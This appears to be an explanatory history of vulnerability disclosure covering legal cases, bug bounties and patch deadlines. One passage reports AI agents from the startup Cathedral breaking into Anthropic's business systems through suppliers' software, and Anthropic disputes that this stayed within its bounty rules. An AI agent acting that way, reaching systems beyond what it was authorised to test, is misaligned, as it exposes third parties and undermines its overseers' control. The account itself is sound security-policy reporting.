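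The Organization for Internet Safety (OIS, 2003) published its own draft rules in June and said that leading researchers and vendors had worked on them together. The rules were voluntary. Under them, researchers would keep flaws quiet and follow a strict procedure with the vendor, according to *OIS Releases Vulnerability Reporting Plan* (Fisher, 2003). OIS released the first full version at the Black Hat conference in July and asked for more comments in 2004.

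Many independent researchers did not want to be involved with OIS. Dave Aitel, a former @stake consultant who ran the security company Immunity, said in eWeek's *OIS Fights Internet Danger* that OIS was lobbying for "the removal of noncompliant security researchers". He believed it wanted to tell Congress that the whole field supported its rules and then ask for a law. In 2001, Culp had denied wanting one. Coombs (2003) objected on Bugtraq that some security software vendors and researchers made money from such procedures, and that the interests of these few did not outweigh everyone else's.

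These codes would have made little difference to Code Red, because eEye had told Microsoft first and waited for the patch before publishing. Another 30 days' delay would have kept eEye's details of the flaw private until 18 July, the day before the big outbreak. That might have slowed HighSpeed Junkie down, but HighSpeed Junkie had not signed any code, and anyone could study the patch to find the flaw.

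### Public attack tools

Culp's essay also covered programs that check whether a computer has a particular flaw. He approved of them if they did no damage and only a legitimate administrator could use them. He thought it was better not to build a tool that couldn't be restricted this way. Microsoft's coalition suggested tying each copy of a scanning program to a fixed set of addresses, or selling it under a restrictive licence. Forno called this useless, because many similar tools were free or came from companies outside the coalition.

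Schneier pointed out that attackers and administrators often use the same programs, and that the difference is sometimes "merely marketing". Critics had vilified Dan Farmer for writing SATAN, which scans networks for weaknesses, but by 2001 companies were selling products that did the same job. The L0pht's password cracker, L0phtCrack, had a new version for network administrators. Schneier admitted that this blurred the line he had drawn between useful research and irresponsible exploits. When in doubt, he preferred to give information to the people who needed it, even if criminals got it too.

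Defenders also need working attacks to persuade their managers. McClure and Scambray (2000), in *Anti-hacking method of full disclosure under attack*, asked whether it was more effective to tell a manager that the network was insecure or to show him his own cracked password. They had a book on hacking techniques to sell, but readers had told them that such demonstrations helped convince senior managers. Culp's aspirin comparison doesn't cover this use of exploits either, since an administrator may need the exploit to get the money and time for patching.

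In 2003 H. D. Moore (not the Moore who studied Code Red) released Metasploit, a free program that collects working exploits and lets testers run them in a standard way. It would have been both valuable and irresponsible by Schneier's 2001 rule. Companies can use Metasploit to check whether their patches work, but it also saves intruders from having to write their own exploits.

The argument returned around 2019 and 2020, this time over the tools that many red teams publish. Red teams are testers whom organisations hire to imitate real attackers. Some break-in investigators complained that criminals and foreign spies were also using the tools. The testers replied that defenders cannot tell whether an alarm works until they have tested it with a realistic attack.

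Both sides had a point. Counting how often criminals use a public tool does not settle the matter, and neither do the five worms Culp cited, because without public tools some criminals would give up but others would write or buy their own. The benefits and harms also fall on different people. Large companies can pay for red teams and learn from the tests. Small businesses and home users, who owned many of the machines that Code Red infected, mostly cannot, but criminals can use the same tools against them.

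## Lawsuits, arrests and the growth of permission for researchers

While researchers and vendors argued over voluntary codes, some companies turned to the courts, helped by two American laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA) makes it a crime to get into a computer without authorisation, and lets victims sue. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA) bans breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works and distributing tools that do so. Because programs are copyrighted, researchers could violate the DMCA at home by examining products they had bought. Congress included exceptions for encryption research and security testing, but few researchers could be sure of meeting all the conditions.

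Companies, a transit authority and federal prosecutors used these and other laws in four well-known disputes between 2000 and 2008, and the information became public in all four.

### Felten and Sklyarov

In September 2000 the Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), a group of about 200 music and technology companies, invited the public to break its copy protection. Contestants had three weeks and could win up to $10,000. Four of the six technologies were watermarks, faint signals hidden in a recording that a music player would check to see whether copying was allowed. For each watermark, contestants received marked and unmarked versions of one song, and only a marked version of a second. They had to remove the mark from the second song without spoiling the sound.

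Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, worked on the challenge with colleagues from Princeton, Rice University and Xerox. They compared the two versions of the first song to see what the watermark had changed, and SDMI's automated checker accepted their attacks on all four watermarks. They gave up any claim to the prize because winners had to keep their methods confidential.

The team planned to present a paper at a workshop in Pittsburgh in April 2001. On 9 April Matthew Oppenheim of the Recording Industry Association of America, who was also SDMI's secretary, warned Felten that publication could lead to legal action under the DMCA. The industry argued that SDMI had given permission to attack the samples, but not to publish the results. One of the watermarks was already in commercial use. The researchers thought that designers would repeat the mistakes if nobody explained them.

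Felten withdrew the paper on 26 April, the day he was due to present it. By then the website Cryptome had posted a draft, along with Oppenheim's letter. The recording industry said it had never intended to sue. In June the researchers sued, with help from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, and asked a federal court to confirm their right to publish. They presented the paper at a conference in Washington in August, and nobody tried to stop them. The judge dismissed their case that November, and no court ever decided whether the DMCA could block a scientific paper.

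Dmitry Sklyarov, a 26-year-old Russian programmer, got into much worse trouble that summer. He had helped his employer, the Moscow company ElcomSoft, write a program that removed the restrictions from Adobe's electronic books. A buyer could then back up a book, have it read aloud or give copies to strangers. The program was legal in Russia, but ElcomSoft had also sold it to Americans over the internet, and Adobe complained to the FBI.

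In July 2001 Sklyarov gave a talk at DEF CON in Las Vegas on weaknesses in e-book protection. One scheme he described only moved each letter 13 places along the alphabet. FBI agents arrested him on 16 July as he was preparing to fly home, and he spent three weeks in custody. Adobe called for his release after a week of protests, but the decision to drop the case was up to prosecutors, and they continued. In August a grand jury indicted Sklyarov and ElcomSoft under the DMCA.

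In December prosecutors let him go home in return for his testimony. A jury in San Jose acquitted ElcomSoft a year later. The foreman said jurors thought the program was illegal but were not convinced the company had meant to break the law.

The charges against Sklyarov were about selling the program, although people often say the FBI arrested him for giving a talk. Because the arrest followed his talk, it frightened people who only gave talks. Prosecuting him did not conceal the weaknesses, since he had already explained them to a full room and his slides were online.

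The DMCA silenced some researchers. In August 2001 the Dutch cryptographer Niels Ferguson announced that he had broken Intel's system for protecting digital video but would not publish the details, because he travelled to the United States and feared arrest. Other researchers published an attack on the same system within months. Unlike Ferguson, most researchers who drop a project after a lawyer's letter don't announce it, so the famous cases probably make legal threats look less effective than they were.

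In July 2002, Hewlett-Packard threatened a group called SNOsoft under the DMCA after a member posted an exploit for HP's Tru64 Unix system to Bugtraq. An HP vice president wrote to demand the exploit's removal and mentioned fines of up to $500,000 and five years in prison. SNOsoft contacted the EFF and made the letter public, and HP withdrew the threat. Netragard, a security company whose founder also co-founded SNOsoft, says in *Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure* that HP had done nothing for many months after learning of the flaw, and that the Bugtraq post left HP with no choice but to fix it.

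### Lynn and the Boston students

Michael Lynn worked for Internet Security Systems (ISS), one of the firms in Microsoft's 2001 coalition. He had found a way to run his own code on Cisco routers, the machines that direct much of the internet's traffic. Many engineers had assumed that attackers could only crash these routers. In April 2005, Cisco had released a fix for the flaw he used, but had not told customers how serious the flaw was.

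Lynn was due to speak at the Black Hat conference in Las Vegas on 27 July. ISS first approved the talk, then decided with Cisco to stop it. Cisco sent workers to cut his slides out of the printed conference books and replaced the CDs. Lynn resigned from ISS about two hours before his slot and gave the talk anyway. He demonstrated the attack but left out the code needed to copy it.

Cisco and ISS sued Lynn and the conference organisers the same day. They claimed that he had infringed copyright, revealed trade secrets and broken his contracts, partly by reverse-engineering Cisco's software, which its licence forbade. They did not rely on anti-hacking law. Cisco said it was concerned about customers who had not yet installed the fix. Lynn thought customers would not hurry to install it unless they knew that an attacker could take over their routers.

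The case was over in a day. Lynn agreed to a permanent court order that barred him from discussing the material further, and he had to hand over what he had. But several hundred people had heard the talk, and copies of the slides spread across the web. ISS's lawyers sent letters to sites that hosted them, with little effect. Secrecy had some success, in that Lynn never published his exploit code, but he had decided not to publish it before anyone sued him.

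Three years later the Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority (MBTA), which runs Boston's subway, went to court over a talk that three MIT students were due to give at DEF CON on Sunday, 10 August 2008. The students, Zack Anderson, R. J. Ryan and Alessandro Chiesa, had studied the subway's fare cards for a class and found ways to add value to them without paying. They met MBTA officials a few days before the talk and thought the meeting had settled the matter.

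On Friday the MBTA sued the students and MIT under the CFAA, saying the students had not given it enough information, or enough time to protect its fare system. The students said they had always meant to leave out details an attacker would need. On Saturday a federal judge issued a ten-day order forbidding them to provide information that would help anyone get around the fare system's security, and they cancelled the talk.

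The order stopped the three students from discussing documents that anyone could read. DEF CON had already given thousands of people CDs with the slides. The MBTA also attached the students' confidential report, which contained details not in the slides, to its public court papers.

On 19 August a second judge, George O'Toole, refused the MBTA's request to extend the ban for several months. He thought the CFAA probably covered sending harmful code to a computer, not speaking to an audience. The MBTA later dropped the case, and the students agreed to help it improve the system.

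### New permission in US law

Researchers needed permission to do the work as well as to talk about it. The DMCA lets the Librarian of Congress grant exemptions every three years, on the advice of the Copyright Office. In 2006 the Librarian allowed people to break the copy protection on music CDs to investigate security problems, after Sony sold discs whose protection left customers' computers open to attack. In 2010 he did the same for video games.

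A much wider exemption followed in 2015. It covered good-faith security research on consumer devices, voting machines, cars and medical implants, though most of it took effect only a year later. In 2018 the Librarian removed the list of permitted devices. Until 2021 researchers also lost the exemption if they broke any other law during their work, so a mistake about the CFAA could bring copyright liability as well.

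The exemption has two large gaps. It covers breaking a lock but not distributing a tool for others to do so, which means it would not have helped ElcomSoft, and it gives no protection against other laws. It also expires unless the Librarian renews it. The current exemptions run until October 2027, the date that *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure law, gives for the next round. Researchers want that round to cover tests of whether AI systems are trustworthy. AI companies have also made their own written promises on this subject.

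The CFAA was harder to change because its central phrase was vague. It punishes anyone who "exceeds authorized access", and prosecutors sometimes argued that this included using a computer in a way its owner had forbidden. On that reading, a website's owner could make testing a crime by banning it in the terms of service.

The Supreme Court rejected this reading in Van Buren v. United States in June 2021. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use only for police work. The court held, by six votes to three, that he had not violated the CFAA. Justice Amy Coney Barrett compared access to a gate that is either up or down. People exceed their access if they enter files or databases that are closed to them, but not if they misuse information they are entitled to see.

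Voatz, which made a voting app, had filed a brief in the case arguing that security researchers should work only with a company's permission. Months earlier, MIT researchers had found serious flaws in the app without asking for permission. About 70 security specialists and organisations signed a letter opposing Voatz's position.

Van Buren makes it harder to prosecute someone who merely broke a website's terms. But the Supreme Court left open whether a gate has to be technical, like a password, or can also be a written rule. Many security flaws are missing gates that the owner thought were in place. Suppose a researcher changes one digit in a web address and sees another customer's bill. Nothing blocked him, but the site's owner would say he had no right to be there. Andrew Auernheimer went to prison in 2013 for something similar. He and a friend had collected about 114,000 email addresses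 of iPad owners from an AT&T server that required no password. An appeals court threw out his conviction the next year because prosecutors had tried him in the wrong state, without settling whether his access was unauthorized. Auernheimer had passed the addresses to a gossip website, which a careful researcher would not do, but careful researchers face the same legal question.

In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. Only Congress can revise the Act, so Netragard is wrong to describe this policy as a revision of it. The policy binds only federal prosecutors, so states can still prosecute under their own laws and companies can still sue. A later attorney general can also withdraw it.

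The department's definition covers work whose sole purpose is to test, investigate or correct a flaw. Researchers must also design the work "to avoid any harm to individuals or the public" and use what they learn mainly to make the type of product they tested, or its users, safer. Someone who looks for flaws in order to extort money from the owner does not qualify.

The limits on what a well-meaning researcher can do are less clear. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek that anyone could open without a password and that held more than a million log entries, including users' chats. Wiz did not know whom to tell, so it wrote to every DeepSeek email address and LinkedIn profile it could find or guess. DeepSeek soon closed the database.

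Netragard thinks Wiz went too far, because its staff ran queries to see what the database contained when they could have stopped after finding it open. It also accuses Wiz of using the discovery for marketing, but that complaint is weak, since the database was closed by the time Wiz published. The complaint about the queries is more serious, though it is hard to tell a company how urgent a leak is without looking at what has leaked. The Justice Department's definition does not specify how much a researcher may look at.

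Researchers can face threats even when they do very little probing. In February 2026, another issue of *Policy Pulse* (2026) reported that someone had threatened to prosecute a researcher who found children's data exposed.

### Britain, Belgium and Latvia

Britain's Computer Misuse Act of 1990 makes unauthorised access to a computer a crime, even if the person means well and does no damage. In January 2026 the CyberUp Campaign told Parliament in its *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill submission* (2026) that the Act criminalises vulnerability research and threat intelligence, the study of attackers and their methods. The campaign has wanted a legal defence for such work since 2020.

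British officials have been asking researchers to report vulnerabilities. The National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to set up a way to receive these reports, and its *Vulnerability disclosure Toolkit v2* warns that finders may otherwise go public. The Home Office opened its own reporting channel through HackerOne, a company that runs such schemes. But a researcher who follows the Home Office's instructions could still face prosecution, according to experts cited in Digital Watch's *UK Home Office’s new vulnerability reporting policy creates legal risks*.

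The security minister, Dan Jarvis, promised in December 2025 to reform the Computer Misuse Act. On 13 May 2026 the government announced that it would include the change in a new National Security Bill. The consultancy Steelwise, in *Computer Misuse Act reform is finally on the bill*, expects a defence for good-faith work such as vulnerability research. Researchers can rely on the defence only once Parliament has passed it and it has come into force.

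Belgium has had such a law since February 2023. It protects people who look for flaws in Belgian systems, even if the owner never invited them. They must intend no harm, do no more than they need to confirm the flaw, and report it quickly to both the owner and the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium, a government agency. They also need the agency's consent before they publish. Full-disclosure supporters of the 1990s, who published flaws on the Bugtraq mailing list, would have objected to this last condition because it applies even when nobody acts on a researcher's report. In exchange, the law protects researchers from prosecution even if the owner objects, a protection they never had in the United States.

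Latvia may follow. On 29 July 2026, its defence ministry opened a consultation on a draft that would let people probe the systems of essential services and other regulated organisations. They could look at data "only to the extent necessary for vulnerability discovery". *Policy Pulse* (2026) noted in August that protection under the draft would depend on what researchers do, not on what they intended. This could make cases easier to decide, because nobody would have to prove a motive, but an honest researcher who opened more files than necessary might lose protection.

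### From hackers to professionals

Legislators and companies were unlikely to offer these protections to people they regarded as vandals. In *Wearing Many Hats* (2022), a study for the research institute Data & Society, Goerzen and Coleman argue that hackers did much to change their own reputation in the 1990s. Hackers published advisories that looked like a company's, built relationships with journalists, and borrowed the terms "white hat" and "black hat" from old Westerns to separate themselves from criminals. Some called themselves "grey hats", which let them work with companies while keeping the right to embarrass them.

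Publishing flaws showed that the hackers were skilled and persuaded companies that they needed such people. The L0pht, a group that later became part of @stake, did this with its advisories. Some hackers hated the result, and around 2000 a movement called Anti-Sec opposed publishing exploits, arguing that it mostly helped the security industry frighten customers into buying its products.

By the late 2000s many researchers had salaries, but those who reported flaws to vendors in their own time usually received only a line of thanks. At the CanSecWest conference in Vancouver in March 2009, Charlie Miller, Dino Dai Zovi and Alex Sotirov held up a sign that read "No More Free Bugs". Miller had just won $5,000 in the conference's hacking contest with a flaw in Apple's Safari browser that he had found a year earlier and kept to himself.

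The three argued that vendors already paid employees and consultants to find flaws, so they should not expect strangers to do the same work for free. Flaws also had a market price, because brokers and government agencies bought them. The three wanted vendors to make the offer, to avoid the appearance of extortion that had worried Rain Forest Puppy. But treating flaws as property could leave users at risk. Safari users were exposed to Miller's flaw for the year he kept it secret while waiting for the contest.

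Netscape offered bounties for flaws in its browser in 1995, Mozilla did the same in 2004, and Google started paying for flaws in Chrome in 2010. Microsoft waited until June 2013, when it offered up to $100,000 for new ways around Windows' built-in defences and up to $11,000 for each flaw in a test version of Internet Explorer 11.

The second offer was for flaws in a pre-release version of Internet Explorer. Katie Moussouris, who ran the programme, had noticed that researchers were holding flaws back until Microsoft released the finished product. Brokers paid nothing for flaws in software that hardly anyone used yet, so Microsoft could buy them before the release without outbidding the brokers, and fix them before millions of people had installed the browser. The offer ran for 30 days, and Microsoft spent about $28,000 on it.

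### Hack the Pentagon and the 2020 directive

The US Defense Department ran the federal government's first bug bounty, Hack the Pentagon, from 18 April to 12 May 2016. HackerOne managed the programme, and about 1,400 people signed up. Roughly 250 of them sent in at least one report, and the department accepted 138 reports as valid and new. The programme cost about $150,000, around half of which went to the hackers.

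Defense Secretary Ash Carter estimated that a normal outside audit would have cost more than $1 million, though nobody carried one out for comparison. But the programme cost less than $1,100 per valid report, which is cheap by the standards of security consultants. The hackers were limited to five public websites and could not touch the systems that run weapons or hold secrets. A bounty also attracts people to whatever is quickest to find, so they can skip the dull parts that an auditor would have to examine.

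The costs don't include the time of people who earned nothing. David Dworken, who had just left high school, reported six flaws between his exams. He received no money because others had already reported all of them, but Carter praised him in public and recruiters contacted him about internships. More than 1,100 people signed up and never submitted a report.

That November the department published a standing policy that let anyone report flaws in its public websites but offered no payment. In September 2020 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which oversees the security of civilian agencies, required nearly all of them to adopt one too. Its Binding Operational Directive 20-01 gave agencies 180 days to publish a disclosure policy and two years to extend it to all their internet-facing systems. The directive did not cover the military or the intelligence agencies.

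Agencies had to promise not to take legal action against people who tried in good faith to follow the policy. They had to accept anonymous reports and reports from foreigners. They could ask a researcher to wait a reasonable time before publishing, but could not demand permanent silence. CISA did not require them to pay for reports. Some governments now require similar policies from private companies. Australia has required them from makers of consumer smart devices since 4 March 2026, according to Policy Pulse.

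### The complaint that bounties buy silence

Private companies often demand more of researchers than CISA allowed its agencies to. In *Bounty Everything* (2022), also for Data & Society, Ryan Ellis and Yuan Stevens compare bounty hunters to drivers and couriers who find work through apps. The company decides which reports qualify and how much to pay for them. The hunters bear the risk of finding nothing, or of finding a flaw that someone else has already reported, as Dworken did. They also have little say over publication, because many programmes make secrecy a condition of payment or participation.

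In 2017 Kevin Finisterre, one of SNOsoft's founders, found that the Chinese drone maker DJI had left the keys to private customer data where anyone could read them. DJI offered him $30,000 under its new bounty programme, but the contract it sent would have restricted what he could say and, in his view, did not protect him from a lawsuit. While they negotiated, DJI's lawyers sent a letter that mentioned the CFAA, the same kind of threat HP had made against SNOsoft fifteen years earlier. Finisterre gave up the money and published his account.

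In 2016 two hackers stole data on 57 million Uber riders and drivers and demanded money. Uber paid them $100,000 through its bounty programme and had them sign agreements that falsely stated they had taken no data. It did not disclose the breach to the public for a year. In 2022 a jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, of obstructing a federal investigation and concealing a crime. Because the hackers were thieves, the case reveals little about ordinary bounties, but it shows how easily a company can use bounty paperwork to hide a break-in.

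The lawyer Kendra Albert made a broader version of the complaint in a 2025 conference talk, which Bruce Schneier recommended in *Legal Restrictions on Vulnerability Disclosure* (2025) on his blog, Schneier on Security. Albert said that bounty agreements let companies silence researchers and then leave the flaws unfixed. The threat of publication was supposed to prevent this. A reader commented below Schneier's post that a few bounty platforms now hold large numbers of unfixed flaws, which makes them attractive to intelligence agencies.

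Companies have a decent reason to ask for secrecy while they fix a flaw, and for many researchers a bug bounty's terms are the only written permission they will ever get. Secrecy with no end date is much harder to defend. After the fix, it protects the company's reputation but does nothing for its customers, and if the company never fixes the flaw, it leaves them exposed without their knowledge.

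### Cathedral and Anthropic

A bounty's rules also set the limits on what a researcher may do, and the company that wrote them is usually the first to interpret them. On 26 October 2026 Cathedral, a security startup, announced that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours. Four former staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, Elon Musk's disbanded cost-cutting office, had founded the company months earlier. Tangermann (2026) reported in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* that it had already raised $160 million and had contracts with at least three federal agencies.

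Cathedral said the agents got in through other companies' software that Anthropic used for sales, personnel and IT. They reached salary details, job offers, meeting transcripts and internal messages, some of which discussed Anthropic's advanced models. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the test took place under Anthropic's disclosure programme, which invites outsiders to test its systems. Cathedral said it had looked at as little data as possible, in line with good research practice.

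Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of business systems but said it had not reached source code, customers' conversations or model weights (the trained parameters that make up an AI model). Anthropic said Cathedral had spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before it gave up and turned to the other companies' products. Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. Anthropic found no sign that anyone else had used the flaws.

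The two companies disagree about whether this was permitted research. Герцен (2026) reported in *Стартап взломал Anthropic с помощью ИИ-агентов за 12 часов* that Anthropic accused Cathedral of breaking its bug-bounty rules. According to Chowdhary, Anthropic also said that Cathedral had overstated what the findings meant for national security and had not disclosed all of its testing. Each company has an interest in its own version. Cathedral sells security and gained a great deal of publicity, while Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and had reason to play down the intrusion.

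Even a generous bounty programme can only give permission for systems that the company controls. Anthropic seems to accept this limit in its own research, since its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers closed-source software only where Anthropic has "obtained appropriate authorization" to study it. If Cathedral's agents attacked software that ran on the suppliers' own machines, Anthropic's invitation may not have covered the attack, however little data the agents read. Neither the suppliers nor the flaws have been named publicly, so outsiders cannot tell whether Cathedral needed the suppliers' permission or whether the suppliers' other customers are still exposed.

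## How long to wait before publishing a flaw

A disclosure window is the time a finder gives a vendor to fix a flaw before publishing it. If the window is long, the vendor may put off the repair and attackers may find the flaw in the meantime, but if it is too short, the details may come out before users have a patch. For about a decade, many researchers used a 90-day window. On 16 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would wait only 30 days for the most serious flaws, because AI models had made it more likely that somebody else would find them.

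### From 45 days to 90

In October 2000 CERT/CC dropped its rule of keeping flaws secret until a repair or workaround existed. In *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, Hernan (2000) announced on Bugtraq that CERT/CC would publish flaws 45 days after the first report, whether or not the vendor had a patch. It would publish sooner if attackers were already using a flaw, and later if the repair meant changing a technical standard. Before the change, its advisories had covered only flaws it considered particularly serious, according to IT World Canada's *U.S. centre steps up disclosure of security holes*. Government Technology reported that CERT/CC still refused to publish exploits.

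CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still sets a limit of 45 days. CERT/CC argues that if no responsible body publishes flaws, the people who find them feel they have to do it themselves to force vendors to act. It sees no point in a shorter limit, because large organisations already struggle to meet this one. In practice the limit is fairly flexible, since CERT/CC negotiates other dates with vendors and does not promise to publish every flaw.

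In *Rebooting Responsible Disclosure* (2010), Google's security staff complained that vendors were using the phrase "responsible disclosure" to justify delays, sometimes of years, while attackers found the same flaws. They suggested an upper limit of 60 days for a critical flaw in widely used software. They later added that after 60 days users were better off knowing enough to switch off a vulnerable service, and that the limit was not meant to punish slow vendors. One reader objected that anyone who looks after thousands of computers would rather wait for a reliable patch than install one the vendor had rushed. In 2013 Google set a limit of seven days for critical flaws that attackers were already exploiting, according to Internet News' *Is 7 Days Enough for Responsible Disclosure?* (2013).

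The 90-day window became well known through Project Zero, a team Google set up in 2014 to look for flaws in other companies' software as well as its own. Google Project Zero (2019) explained that for more than a decade, its researchers had previously let vendors choose when a flaw would be published. Many fixes had taken over six months, and some flaws had never been fixed.

In February 2015, Google (2015) extended the 90-day rule to all its researchers and added a grace period of up to 14 days for vendors whose patch was nearly ready. Before the change, one vendor's monthly update had been due two days after a deadline. Google also reported that vendors had fixed 95% of recent flaws in time. This figure was biased upward because it covered only flaws that Project Zero had reported since October and vendors had already fixed. Less than five months had passed, so the count could not include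 any repair that took longer than that.

Later figures are more reliable. Between February 2015 and July 2025, Google Project Zero counted 1,927 flaws with a 90-day deadline. Vendors fixed 1,629 of them (85%) within 90 days and another 238 during the grace period, and Project Zero published 60 without a patch. It had extended a deadline only ten times in its history. The longest extension was for Spectre and Meltdown, design flaws in processors, which it kept private for 216 days.

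Deadlines probably sped up repairs. One vendor's response time improved by 40% over seven years. But Project Zero acknowledges that some vendors put its reports ahead of reports without a deadline, so part of the improvement may have come from making other researchers' reports wait longer.

The Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and reports them to vendors, allows 120 days before publication. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, sampled 1,417 of its advisories and found that the median fix took between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. Vendors seem to work to the deadline they are given, though the two programmes report different kinds of flaws.

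### Time to install the patch

Until the end of 2019, Project Zero usually published a flaw once the vendor had fixed it. Some vendors complained that most users had not installed the patch by then. Project Zero complained that vendors in a hurry sometimes fixed only the exact case in the report, so attackers could get around the fix with a small change to their exploit.

Willis (2020) announced a year's trial in which Project Zero would hold back the details for the full 90 days, even if a patch came sooner. A vendor that released a patch on day 20 would have 70 days to get it installed. The team hoped this would reward vendors for working faster and leave time for thorough repairs.

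Willis (2021) reported that it did not significantly change how long patches took, and vendors still worried about details coming out too soon. Project Zero therefore set separate periods for releasing a patch and installing it. Vendors have 90 days to release a patch, and if they meet the deadline, the details stay private for another 30 days. If a vendor releases a patch on day 47, for instance, Project Zero publishes on day 77. Willis admitted that defenders would have to wait longer for details they needed to test patches and detect attacks.

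Willis also planned to shorten both periods gradually, starting with 84 and 28 days in 2022. But the periods in Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* are still 90 and 30 days.

In July 2025, Project Zero changed its policy again to address delays between companies. When a chip maker repairs a driver, phone makers have to add the repair to their own software before their customers can install it. Willis (2025) called this delay the "upstream patch gap". On a trial basis, Project Zero now announces, within about a week of reporting a flaw, which vendor received the report, which product it concerns and when the deadline expires. A phone maker that sees the notice can ask the chip maker about the repair.

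The notice contains no technical details, and Willis called it "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". That view was reasonable when finding the flaw still took an expert weeks of work. It is less reasonable if an attacker can have a capable model keep searching the named product for the flaw. OpenAI wrote in an October 2026 plan that "Even limited details can reveal a vulnerability" (Zorz, 2026, *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*).

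### Faster patches and more attacks

Economists at Carnegie Mellon University, the home of CERT/CC, tried to work out how long the window should be. Arora, Telang and Xu's *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* models a public body that decides how long to keep a flaw secret and a vendor that decides when to release the patch. The vendor pays for the repair, but its customers suffer most of the damage from attacks, so a vendor left alone takes longer than is best overall. A publication date makes delay more expensive for the vendor. The economists concluded that neither permanent secrecy nor immediate publication was best, and that a body like CERT/CC could get patches sooner by shortening the window.

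How far to shorten the wait before publishing a flaw depends on how vendors and attackers react. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) studied how vendors responded to flaws from the early 2000s. They estimated that a vendor that had not yet patched a flaw was about two and a half times as likely to do so on any given day once the flaw was public.

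In The Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), a blogger plotted the economists' raw data and found that vendors took longer to patch public flaws than flaws only they knew about. He suggested that finders tend to report the worst flaws privately, and vendors fix the worst flaws first. But after adjusting for severity and other differences, he concluded that vendors took 35% longer to patch privately reported flaws than public ones, or 63% longer in a second model.

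He seems to have misread the first model. In this kind of analysis, a positive coefficient means that the patch arrives sooner. The coefficients he printed imply that private reports led to faster patches for flaws of average severity in 2001 and 2002, and slower ones in 2003. Publicity plausibly speeds up patches, and Project Zero's experience supports the idea, but the estimate depends a lot on how the analyst adjusts for the kinds of flaws people publish.

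In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) used honeypots to study attackers. Honeypots are computers that have no legitimate users and exist only to attract attacks. They recorded all traffic to 14 honeypots during nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003, then searched it for attempts to exploit 328 flaws picked at random from a public database.

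When a vendor patched a secret flaw, attacks on it jumped and then gradually declined. Patching an already public flaw reduced attacks. The jump fits what Marc Maiffret of eEye said after Code Red, that attackers learn about flaws from the patches. The results for secret flaws are shaky, because only 38 of the flaws were secret at the start and five at the end. Honeypots also miss attackers who target a particular organisation, and those attackers are the most likely to use a secret flaw.

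A later study, *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, compared flaws made public through full disclosure with flaws disclosed in a more limited way. Full disclosure raised the risk of a first attack, and attacks then spread faster and reached more of the possible targets. Publishing a flaw before the patch is ready therefore exposes users to more attacks, and a deadline does more good than harm only if vendors usually meet it.

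### The chance that someone else finds it

In 2004 Eric Rescorla, an internet security engineer, asked in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* whether people should look for flaws at all. If no attacker would ever have found a particular flaw, disclosing it only endangers the users who don't install the patch. He argued that searching is worthwhile if attackers would have found the same flaws anyway, or if repairs noticeably reduce the number left. He checked public records for several operating systems and saw no clear decline in how many flaws people found in a version as it aged. He concluded that disclosure was probably not worthwhile.

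Andy Ozment disagreed in a 2005 paper on rediscovery. He pointed out that Microsoft sometimes credited several independent finders with the same flaw in its bulletins. He also found signs that the supply of flaws was shrinking in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers check their code unusually carefully. The following year he and Stuart Schechter confirmed a slow decline there. Half of the old flaws reported during their seven-and-a-half-year study had taken more than two and a half years to come to light.

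Rescorla and Ozment could both be right, since a small, heavily audited project may run low on flaws long before Windows does. The surge of reports in 2026 has not settled the question. Where they could date the code, Lbath and colleagues found that reports of severe flaws at least ten years old were 6 to 11 times as frequent from July to October 2026 as in 2025. They saw no sign that old flaws were running out. But with far more people and models searching, reports could rise for a while even as the supply shrinks.

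Two research groups published estimates in 2017 of how often flaws are rediscovered. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, studied about 200 zero-day exploits that a private group had collected over 14 years. They estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7% of the underlying flaws each year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris examined more than 4,300 flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Android and the encryption library OpenSSL, looking for those that a second person had independently reported. They estimated that 15% to 20% of flaws are rediscovered each year.

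The two groups counted different kinds of flaws. RAND got its flaws from people who wanted to keep them secret and had good reason to prefer obscure ones. RAND also learned of a rediscovery only if it became public, so it missed other groups that secretly held the same flaw. Herr and colleagues used reports to popular projects, where many people search the same code with the same tools, often for a bounty. Many of these flaws could never have been turned into a usable exploit. Neither group could count criminals or spies who found a flaw and told nobody, so both figures are probably too low for the flaws they covered.

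To convert a yearly rediscovery rate to a disclosure window of d days, suppose that p is the chance that someone else finds a given flaw within a year, and that this chance is spread evenly over time. The chance that nobody finds it is 1 − p over a year and (1 − p)^(d/365) over d days, so the chance of rediscovery within d days is 1 − (1 − p)^(d/365). The last row of the table uses an invented rate to show what would happen if AI made rediscovery very common.

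| Chance of rediscovery in a year | Within 30 days | Within 45 days | Within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (RAND) | 0.5% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| 20% (upper estimate of Herr and colleagues) | 1.8% | 2.7% | 5.4% |
| 90% (hypothetical) | 17% | 25% | 43% |

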